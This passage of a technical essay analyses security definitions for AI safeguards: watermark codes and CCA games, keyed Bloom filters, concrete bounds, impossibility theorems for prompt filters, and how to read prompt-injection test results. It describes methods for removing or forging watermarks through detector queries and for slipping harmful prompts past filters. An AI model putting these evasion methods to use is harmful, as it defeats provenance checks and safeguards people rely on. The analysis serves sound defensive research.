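where C_fid is the cost of losing a harmless passage and C_sec the cost of obeying a harmful one. For a payment agent that loses £1 in the first case and £99 in the second, the threshold is 1%, so it should drop almost anything suspicious. For a translator with the costs reversed, the threshold is 99%.

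## Systems where the defender holds a secret key

Dongol could prove that a fence works because ordinary software enforces it. Proofs about encryption rely instead on a random key that the adversary doesn't have. A similar proof for another system requires the defender to have a secret that serves the same purpose. Some watermarks for model output have such a secret, and so do Bloom filters, which are compact membership tests.

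### A watermark that looks random

A *watermark* is a hidden signal in a model's output that a detector can find later. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced the *pseudorandom code* as a way to make one. Its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the secret key, but the key holder can recognise a codeword even after some bits have changed. These two properties are hard to combine because correcting errors requires redundancy, which is usually easy to spot.

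The watermark replaces the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. Suppose for simplicity that the model writes bits, and that the next one should be 1 with probability 30%. If the next bit of the codeword is 1, the model writes 1 with probability 60%, and if it is 0, the model writes 0. Half the bits in a codeword are 1, so the model still writes 1 with probability 30%, but its text now agrees with the codeword in 80% of such places. If the next bit has only one possible value, the codeword has no influence, so the watermark needs text with enough unpredictable choices. Each answer gets a fresh codeword, because reusing one would push every answer towards the same opening words.

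In Christ and Gunn's main construction, the secret key is a list of *parity checks*. Each check covers a few positions, and a string passes if it has an even number of 1s in those positions. The public key is a set of strings that pass every check. To make a codeword, the encoder XORs a random selection of these strings and flips a small share of the bits in the result.

The detector counts how many checks a text passes. With 10,000 checks of six positions each, an unrelated text passes about 5,000 and rarely more than 5,150. A text that differs from the unflipped string in 20% of positions passes each check with probability (1 + 0.6⁶)/2 ≈ 52.3%, so it passes about 5,230. If edits raise the difference to 30%, the text passes only about 5,020, too few for the detector to recognise it.

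The codewords look random under *learning parity with noise* (LPN), the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell such noisy combinations from random bits. Christ and Gunn need either a strong version, in which even algorithms with running time 2^(O(√n)) fail on strings of length n, or the ordinary version plus a second assumption.

### Attackers who have seen codewords

Christ and Gunn proved that the detector tolerates errors, but only errors that don't depend on the keys or on earlier codewords. Even honest text can violate this condition, because a long answer contains several codewords in a row and the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Christ and Gunn overlooked this problem in the first version of their paper and then fixed it by masking each codeword with a random string.

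*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that watermarks its answers unless the prompt contains the watermark. An attacker can get an unwatermarked answer without editing any text by asking for a watermarked answer and sending it back as the next prompt. Someone who edits text without having seen any watermarked output can't exploit this.

*Adaptive robustness* rules this out. The adversary receives the public key and picks a message m and the random numbers for encoding it, which together determine a codeword. It then submits a string, and wins if the string differs from the codeword in at most a fraction δ of places and doesn't decode to m.

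Alrabiah and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code has this property for any δ below 1/2. The proof relies on the adversary not knowing which parity checks are in the secret key, since far more checks are consistent with the public key than the detector uses. For a code that can carry either of two messages, δ must be below 1/4, because two random codewords agree in about half their places. An adversary can therefore make a string that differs from each codeword in only about a quarter of its places, and that string can't decode to both messages.

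### The detector as a decoding oracle

Adaptive robustness doesn't let the adversary query the detector. Alrabiah and colleagues add this in a game for *chosen-codeword attacks*, also abbreviated CCA.

1. The challenger generates the keys, publishes the encoding key and flips a fair coin to get a hidden bit b.
2. The adversary submits messages to encode. If b = 0, the challenger returns real codewords. If b = 1, it returns random strings and records which message each one stands for.
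3. The adversary submits strings to decode, before or after any encoding query. If b = 0, the challenger runs the real decoder. If b = 1, it first looks for a recorded string that differs from the query in at most a fraction δ of places. If it finds one, it returns the recorded message. Otherwise it runs the real decoder.
4. The adversary outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

A simple watermark has only one message, "watermarked", so the decoding oracle is a public detector that answers yes or no. The code is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage, and this one condition covers both secrecy and robustness. An adversary that could hide the watermark with few enough edits could submit the edited string and learn b, because the real decoder would miss the watermark while the challenger with b = 1 would report it.

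With δ = 0, this is the CCA2 game for encryption schemes whose ciphertexts look random. When asked to decrypt the challenge, the challenger returns the same message whatever b is, which reveals no more about b than refusing would. A larger δ extends the rule to near copies of the challenge. The challenger only has to count differing bits to apply it, whereas such a rule is hard to write for paraphrases.

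A decoder that tolerates too many errors can fail this game, because the strings it accepts beyond the limit may reveal information about the key. Alrabiah and colleagues therefore put a random number inside each message and derive the encoder's other random choices from that number and the message. The decoder can then rebuild the original codeword, compare it with the received string, and reject the string if it differs by more than δ.

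The proof needs the strong LPN assumption and the *random oracle model*, which treats a hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query. The construction tolerates changes to fewer than 1/32 of the bits. If the encoding key is also secret, the proof doesn't need a random oracle, and the construction can tolerate changes to any fraction δ of the bits below 1/4.

Two papers from June 2026 avoid the random oracle even with a public encoding key. *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model* (Döttling, Joux and colleagues, 2026) achieves full CCA security against a constant fraction of errors. *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes* (Chen, Mao and Yi, 2026) achieves the CCA1 version and argues that CCA security is essential once detectors become public services.

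These results hold for sufficiently long codewords and suitable parameters. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) presents an attack on codes built from parity checks, and the attack also breaks adaptive robustness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, but an operator can't rely on a theorem about the general construction to show that a particular key length is safe.

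Alrabiah and colleagues also consider only substitutions. Deleting one word shifts everything after it, which can leave nearly half the bits in the wrong place. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions, and *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) develops public-key codes for edits more generally.

### What a public detector gives away

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a "detection dilemma" for watermarks in program code. If a detector answers yes or no, an attacker can make one change at a time and stop as soon as the answer is no. The paper therefore reserves detection for the provider.

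A CCA-secure code limits what the attacker gains from this attack but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a text already differs from its codeword in 20% of places and the detector accepts up to 25%. An attacker who flips bits at random undoes some of the existing differences, so removing the watermark takes changes to about 8.3% of the text. With the detector, the attacker can bring the text up to the limit and then test each bit to see whether it matches the codeword. Flipping only matching bits takes changes to just over 5%. The code guarantees that the attacker can't get below 5%, but this gives little protection to short texts. The code files in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* have only 10 to 30 places where a change is possible, and 5% of 20 places is a single change.

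In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on simpler, statistical watermarks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against one of these watermarks at three levels of access to the detector.

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Remove by editing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
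| Forge by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forge by editing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

A yes-or-no answer helped attackers much less than token scores did. A detector that returns a p-value for the whole text is about as dangerous as one that returns token scores, since an attacker can remove a token and see how the p-value changes. But rephrasing usually removed the watermark even when the attacker had no detector. A limit on the number of changed bits offers no protection against someone who rewrites the whole text.

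Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing only one. The model chooses each token with one of the keys at random, so an untouched text should score about equally under both. An attacker who follows the public detector mainly changes the public score, and the provider can test for the imbalance. The strongest forgeries worked on almost all texts, but this test caught most of the forgeries. The provider can set the test's false-alarm rate exactly, because without tampering each token is equally likely to score higher under either key, but no theorem bounds how often an attacker escapes detection.

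A detector's answers to queries can also reveal the defender's secret. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, examined an image watermark that hides the detector's decision boundary behind a fixed secret transformation. Earlier researchers had proved it secure against attackers who only look at images. Lee and Chang recovered the transformation by sending the detector a batch of queries, which exposed every future image too. They compare adding detector access to the step from IND-CPA to IND-CCA1.

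Their repair uses a fresh transformation for each image and hides it with a long-term key. They prove that an efficient adversary with a given limit on its changes does at most negligibly better than random noise with a limit √2 times as large. In their game, though, the adversary makes its queries before it receives the target image, whereas an attacker could still query a public detector afterwards. Lee and Chang report that Google already lets the public check for its SynthID watermark, and that both Google and Anthropic have announced detection services that programs can query.

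Even a perfect detector may not show who wrote a text, because anyone with a public encoding key can add the watermark. To prove authorship, a scheme must be secure in a forgery game. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), the adversary has the public detection key and can ask the owner to watermark objects of its choice. It wins if it produces an object that the detector accepts and that isn't close to any it submitted. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses pseudorandom codes as a building block for unforgeable schemes.

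### Bloom filters

A *Bloom filter* saves memory by storing a set approximately. A lookup returns yes for every member of the set, but also for a small share of other items, called *false positives*. A mail server might use one to store a million approved senders. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the filter needs at least about ten bits per address, however long the addresses are.

A spammer can send test messages to their own account and see which ones get through. The usual analysis of Bloom filters excludes this kind of attack, because it assumes that nobody chooses queries based on earlier answers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) models the attack as a game.

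1. The adversary chooses a set S of n items.
2. The challenger builds a filter for S, using random numbers that it keeps secret.
3. The adversary makes up to t adaptive queries and receives yes or no each time.
4. The adversary names an item x*. It wins if x* is neither in S nor among its queries and the filter says yes to it.

The filter is secure if no efficient adversary wins with probability above ε, the ordinary error rate. The adversary must win with an item it has not already queried, because anyone can find a false positive by trying about 1/ε random items. Real systems often have a similar rule. For example, a mail server might block an address once someone has abused it.

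A filter that uses public hash functions and no secret random numbers fails immediately. The adversary knows S, so it can build its own copy of the filter and search for false positives without making any queries.

Naor and Yogev's repair adds a secret key for a *pseudorandom permutation*, a reversible scramble that nobody without the key can efficiently tell from a random one. The challenger scrambles every member of S before storing it and every query before looking it up. Different items stay different, and the filter still returns yes for every member. The repair adds only the memory for the key, perhaps 128 bits, and one extra computation per query.

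The proof first replaces the keyed permutation with a truly random one. The adversary has never queried x*, so the scrambled form of x* is a random new item, and the filter accepts it with probability at most ε. An adversary that did noticeably better against the real filter could be used to tell the keyed permutation from a random one, which is assumed to be infeasible. The adversary therefore wins against the real filter with probability at most ε plus a negligible amount. The key must stay secret, but the adversary may read the rest of the filter's memory.

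Any *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, is enough for the repair, because cryptographers can build pseudorandom permutations from it. Naor and Yogev also proved that the repair requires one-way functions. Without them, an adversary could efficiently find a set and random numbers that would explain the answers it had seen. It could then build an approximate copy of any filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory, and find false positives in the copy. This attack works even if the filter randomizes its answers or changes its internal state.

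Pseudorandom codes seem to need more than one-way functions. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025) point out that all known constructions rely on hard problems about error-correcting codes. They also rule out a generic construction from a class of building blocks they call local oracles.

### Why the same repair fails for a language model

A Bloom filter only needs to test whether two items are equal. The permutation preserves equality but nothing else about an address, so the filter's correct answers stay the same while its errors move to addresses the adversary can't predict.

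If an operator encrypted "When is delivery due?" with the permutation before passing it to a language model, the model would receive meaningless characters and could not answer. The operator could decrypt the question first or train the model to read the scrambled form. But the system would then respond to the user's words just as it did without encryption, and the same jailbreaks would work.

A model's mistakes are also harder to separate from its correct answers. A harmful request disguised as fiction may succeed because the model has learned to write fiction on request. An operator could train several models from different random starting points and secretly choose one, which might defeat attacks that exploit a quirk of a single training run. This would probably do little against requests disguised as fiction, because all the models would have learned from similar text.

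Watermarking avoids this conflict because its key affects only the model's random choices, and users don't need to understand those.

### Hidden prompts and secret filters as keys

A deployed model's system prompt or filter rules may serve as secrets, but a system prompt is not a uniformly random string like a cryptographic key. If an attacker can narrow the prompt down to a million equally plausible versions, only about 20 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 128 for a typical key. The model's replies can also reveal the prompt, as the experiments with hidden codes and system prompts showed, whereas a keyed permutation's outputs reveal nothing useful about its key unless the underlying assumption is false.

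If the operator added 128 random bits to the prompt and changed them every day, the prompt would be impossible to guess, but a jailbreak that works whatever the bits are would still succeed. The bits don't determine which jailbreaks work, whereas the key in the Bloom filter proof determines which items are false positives, so an adversary without the key can only guess.

A secret filter is closer to a key because it determines which inputs get through, but the number of secret bits alone doesn't protect it. Suppose 1,000 secret bits define the filter's rules. An attacker with unlimited computing power could collect the filter's answers to about 70,000 random inputs and find rules that fit them all. With 99% confidence, those rules would match the filter on at least 99% of inputs drawn the same way. A keyed permutation is believed to be safe from efficient attackers because imitating it well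 would take too much computation. Nobody has shown that the filters operators put around language models are that hard to imitate, and an attacker can succeed without copying the whole filter by finding one harmful input that gets through.

A random key can still protect an agent's actions if ordinary software does the checking. For example, Alice's phone could use a secret key to attach a code to each payment she approves, and the bank could reject payments without a valid code. An attacker who controls the agent's text would then have to forge a code, which cryptography can make infeasible. If the agent holds the key instead, the attacker can get it to attach a valid code to a payment Alice didn't approve.

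## Judging a claimed security bound

Suppose the maker of the contract assistant says that no attacker gains more than a 1% advantage in learning the secret price. Anyone who wants to rely on this claim should ask five questions:

1. *Against which adversaries?* "No attacker" may mean every program that runs within a stated time, or only the three attack programs that the company tried. The claim should also say what the attacker sees and controls.
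2. *With how many queries?* If each reply gives an advantage of 1%, an attacker who collects 100,000 independent replies can be almost certain of the answer.
3. *Over what randomness?* An average can hide a lot. If the price is one of 10,000 values, a recovery rate of 1% may mean that the attacker always recovers 100 of those prices and never recovers the others.
4. *Relative to what baseline?* An attacker with a 1% advantage in a two-way guess is right 50.5% of the time on the scale used here, and 51% of the time on NIST's.
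5. *By test or by proof?*

The first four questions are about what the company is claiming, and the last is about its evidence. The order matters because good evidence may support a different claim from the one the company makes. Preempt's theorem, for example, sets a limit that no attacker could exceed anyway.

### Why "negligible" doesn't apply to one model

Cryptographers usually require an attacker's advantage to be negligible, a condition on how it shrinks as the security parameter k grows. A deployed model has no such parameter, so an attacker's advantage against it is a single number, to which the definition of negligible doesn't apply.

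A model's parameter count can't take the place of k. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search. Developers enlarge models to make them more capable, and this can help the attacker. In Holtzman and West's work, for example, the large Llama model leaked its secret word, but the small ones didn't.

The definition by Villa and colleagues uses a definite number for the permitted advantage ε, but it only requires the adversary to run in polynomial time, without setting a maximum number of steps. A search through every prompt that fits in a single model's context window takes a fixed number of steps, so it counts as polynomial for that model, although nobody could ever finish it.

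### A bound with numbers in it

The alternative is a *concrete* bound, under which any adversary with running time t and q queries has an advantage of at most ε. In their work on symmetric encryption, Bellare and colleagues define a scheme's advantage as the maximum over all adversaries within such limits. They count queries separately from time because getting answers from the real system is usually harder than computing offline. They also add the length of the adversary's program to its running time, because otherwise the program could include a huge table of precomputed answers without increasing t.

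*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) lays out a complete argument of this kind about AES-CBC-MAC, which uses the standard cipher AES to attach check values to messages. The claim is that an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ message blocks has at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance of breaking it, or about one in a million.

This claim rests on a theorem and a conjecture. The theorem shows that the advantage against AES-CBC-MAC is at most the advantage against AES plus (number of blocks)² / 2¹²⁷. With 2⁵⁰ blocks, the added term is 2⁻²⁷. The conjecture is that an attacker with these resources has an advantage of at most 2⁻²¹ against AES. The two terms add up to less than 2⁻²⁰.

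The bound still rests on an unproven assumption, but the assumption concerns one cipher, AES, that many experts have tried to break. Bernstein and Lange explain that cryptanalysts can study AES intensively but can't do the same for each of the hundreds of protocols that use it. Language models have no comparable component. Developers also replace the models often, and failed attacks on one version are weak evidence that the next is secure.

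### A winning prompt that nobody knows

A concrete bound covers *all* adversaries within the stated limits, including ones nobody knows how to write. Suppose some 100-word prompt always gets a fixed model to give a forbidden answer. A program that prints this prompt is an adversary that runs in a fraction of a second and wins with one query. The claim "No efficient adversary wins" is therefore false if such a prompt exists, even if nobody finds it. Counting the program's length toward the adversary's limits doesn't rule out this adversary, because the prompt is short.

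Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions. A *hash function* turns a string of any length into a fixed number of bits, which is 512 for SHA-512. People call it *collision-resistant* if nobody can find two strings with the same output. Such pairs must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, so there is a short program that prints such a pair. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that people who call SHA-512 collision-resistant mean that no human knows this program.

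Human knowledge is hard to define mathematically. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, argues that cryptographers don't need to define it, as long as they state their theorems differently.

### Rogaway's remedy

In a typical theorem, if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then an efficient way to find collisions exists. This is uninformative for a fixed hash function, because an efficient way to find collisions exists whether or not the protocol can be attacked. Rogaway instead writes theorems of the form "if you *know* an attack on the protocol, you also know a way to find collisions." The proof must include an *explicit reduction*, a program that converts the attack into a way to find collisions.

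One of Rogaway's examples is a signature scheme that hashes each message and then signs the hash. Suppose adversary A can forge signatures. A program C generates its own keys, runs A, and signs whatever A asks for. When A produces a forgery, C checks whether the forged message has the same hash as one of the earlier messages. If it does, C has found a collision. If it doesn't, A has signed a new hash, and a similar program B can use A to break the underlying signature scheme. Therefore

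Adv(B) + Adv(C) ≥ Adv(A)

If A succeeds 30% of the time, then B or C succeeds at least 15% of the time. The theorem doesn't require a definition of collision resistance, and it is useful as long as people can't find collisions or break the underlying scheme.

An explicit reduction is possible for an AI system where ordinary software enforces the rule. Suppose Alice's bank rejects every payment without a valid code from her phone. A program could run an attack on her agent, wait for the bank to accept a payment she never approved, and output the code on that payment as a forgery. The same program works whatever model the agent uses.

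For a model that should refuse dangerous requests, the theorem would have to show that anyone who knows a successful jailbreak could use it to solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve. It is hard to see what that problem could be, because a jailbreak is a piece of text, and knowing it doesn't help anyone with a problem such as factoring a large number.

Reductions between the parts of a system are more realistic. Villa and colleagues consider a system in which one module proposes answers and another accepts or rejects them. They prove that if each module is secure for its own criterion, the combination is secure for both. For example, an attacker who gets a harmful answer from the system has also found one that the second module accepts. Evaluators can then concentrate on that module, but it is usually another model and needs its own bound.

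### Drawing the model at random

One reply is that the quantifier problem comes from fixing the model in advance. In the encryption game, the challenger draws a new key each time, so an adversary with one key written into its program almost never wins. Training a language model also involves random numbers, so perhaps the game should draw a new model, or at least a new secret, each time.

This works well if the random draw determines which adversaries win. When the secret is a random two-digit code, an adversary with a hard-coded guess is right only 1% of the time. Keyed Bloom filters benefit in the same way.

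Treating the model as a random draw from its training procedure works less well for jailbreaks. Rogaway considers the same idea for SHA-1, an older hash function with a fixed 160-bit constant. One could treat the constant as a random key, but NIST never said it chose the constant randomly, and a method for finding collisions with this constant would probably work with others. A jailbreak may likewise work on many models from the same training procedure. If it works on 40% of them, the adversary that prints it wins 40% of the time. Users also face the one model that the developer released, so they aren't protected by an average over other models it might have trained.

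Bernstein and Lange describe an attack that would find even a truly random AES key with high probability in about 2⁸⁶ steps, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key. The attack relies on 2⁴³ tables with 2⁴³ entries each, and computing those tables would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. It therefore poses no threat, but the usual definition of security counts only the steps needed to run an attack and ignores those needed to find it.

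Bernstein and Lange show that overestimating attackers in this way can lead people to choose the weaker system. An attack that takes 2⁶⁰ steps to run and 2³⁰⁰ to find looks more dangerous than one that takes 2⁷⁰ steps to run and no effort to find.

One of their repairs is to consider programs that *print* attacks, and to limit the resources used for the printing as well as for the attack. The printing program must also be small, so that it can't contain the finished attack, which excludes the giant AES tables. But a jailbreak may be shorter than any useful search program, so a size limit strict enough to exclude a stored jailbreak would also exclude every realistic attacker.

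Evaluators can still use the underlying idea by reporting how many queries, how much money and how many hours of expert work it took to find a winning prompt. In a June 2026 announcement of a proof about AI guardrails, NIST similarly aims to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford.

### What a test can establish

A security bound is an upper limit on the best adversary's advantage, but a test runs only particular adversaries. If one of them has an advantage of 13%, the best adversary has at least 13%, apart from sampling error. The test therefore gives a lower bound on the best adversary's advantage, which the defender wants to keep small.

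Chen and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks and reported the highest success rate, which was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The maximum is the right figure to report because anyone can lower an average by adding an ineffective attack.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would show with 95% confidence that similar attempts succeed less than 0.05% of the time, but that bound wouldn't apply to a different kind of attack.

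An upper bound has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. It therefore needs a proof about the system's structure, like the theorem about revoking tools, or an assumption that some problem is hard, like those behind encryption. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates what it guarantees from what it measures. Its guarantee covers authority, which the system enforces outside the model's text generation. Its defence against injected instructions stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, but according to the paper, developers can only measure and improve this defence, not guarantee it.

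A proven bound applies only when the proof's premises hold. *MAGIC* (2026) treats an attacker and a defender as players in a game and proves that at equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy, every response the defender might give is "safe with certainty". An earlier theorem guaranteed safety only on average, so a defender whose responses scored +1 nine times in ten and −5 the tenth time would count as safe, with an average of +0.4.

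*MAGIC*'s theorem rules this out only at equilibrium, which training a real model may never reach. The theorem also counts a response as "safe" if the reward function gives it an acceptable score, so a harmful response that is scored wrongly would pass. Someone who cites the theorem for a particular model needs evidence on both points.

### Filters weaker than the model

Claims that a defence is *impossible* need the same scrutiny. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem about prompt filters, which decide whether a prompt may reach the model. Their team includes Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent the indistinguishability game. The theorem has three main premises:

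- A simple program can generate many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, and extra processors don't speed this up.

Ball and colleagues conclude that, for some model, a program can write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. They also prove versions of this result that apply to any polynomial-time filter, but in those versions the model cooperates with the attacker.

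The theorem shows that *some* model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) claims that the results should hold for any filter-based system, but this doesn't follow, because a particular model may not respond to such prompts.

The theorem rules out a general proof that fast filters work for every model, so a company that claims a proof for its own filter must use some fact about the model behind it. Quanta Magazine reports that Fairoze and colleagues exploited the difference in computing power between filter and model to get forbidden answers past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

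A second theorem concerns filters that check the model's *output*. For every model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by a new standard, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Villa and colleagues object that this theorem changes the model and the standard of harm together. An innocent prompt that used to get a harmless answer now gets one that counts as harmful, so the new system violates their requirement that a system work properly when nobody interferes with it. Ball and colleagues defend their setting by arguing that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the interesting cases are those where harm is hard to recognise.

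The objection is reasonable for an operator who has a fixed standard of harm and wants to know whether a filter can enforce it. But it doesn't affect the theorem about prompt filters. Villa and colleagues themselves accept that a filter may need to be about as complex as the model it checks.

Other impossibility results depend just as heavily on their premises. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that if the space of prompts is connected, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't do all three of the following: be continuous, preserve the model's usefulness and make every output strictly safe. If a continuous wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave unchanged the prompts on the border between safe and unsafe.

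This alone shows only that some outputs lie exactly on the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that some are clearly unsafe. They also note that their results don't rule out better training, a different architecture, or a defence that gives up some usefulness.

The proof that NIST publicised is less convincing. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev shows that no checker can verify every true statement about forbidden prompts. The proof uses statements such as "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails.

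This doesn't follow, because a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite guardrail that no prompt gets past. A sound version of the argument would at least have to require the filter to let useful prompts through, as the theorem of Ball and colleagues does.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

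The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Anthropic also says in its system card that resistance to prompt injection was among the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8. How much do zero successes in 129 scenarios establish about the agents' security?

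The first question is who the adversary was. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many injection techniques known to work. If such an attacker never succeeded, the result would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the system resists techniques the attacker doesn't have.

The 0% result also means little without the number of attempts per scenario. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, the same model that had the 0% result, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

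The result depends partly on which scenarios were chosen. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations that users encounter, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of "at most 1%", the testers would need 299 scenarios without a successful attack. Even then, the figure would be an average across situations, and attackers can look for the ones where the agent is weakest.

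The baseline is probably close to zero, because an agent that reads a harmless page will rarely do what an attacker would have wanted. The success rate is then nearly the same as the advantage. But attacks would also never succeed against an agent that refuses to use the web, so the claim needs to include a task completion rate from the same scenarios.

Finally, this test does not prove that the system is secure. The lower bound it gives on the best adversary's advantage is zero, which was already known. The result is more useful as evidence of how much effort an attack takes, since the testers' attackers found nothing that worked in these scenarios with the effort they put in. That evidence may be enough for an agent that compares hotel prices. Willison still advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, so an agent that can move money also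 needs a safeguard that works even when an injection succeeds, such as a payment limit enforced by the bank.
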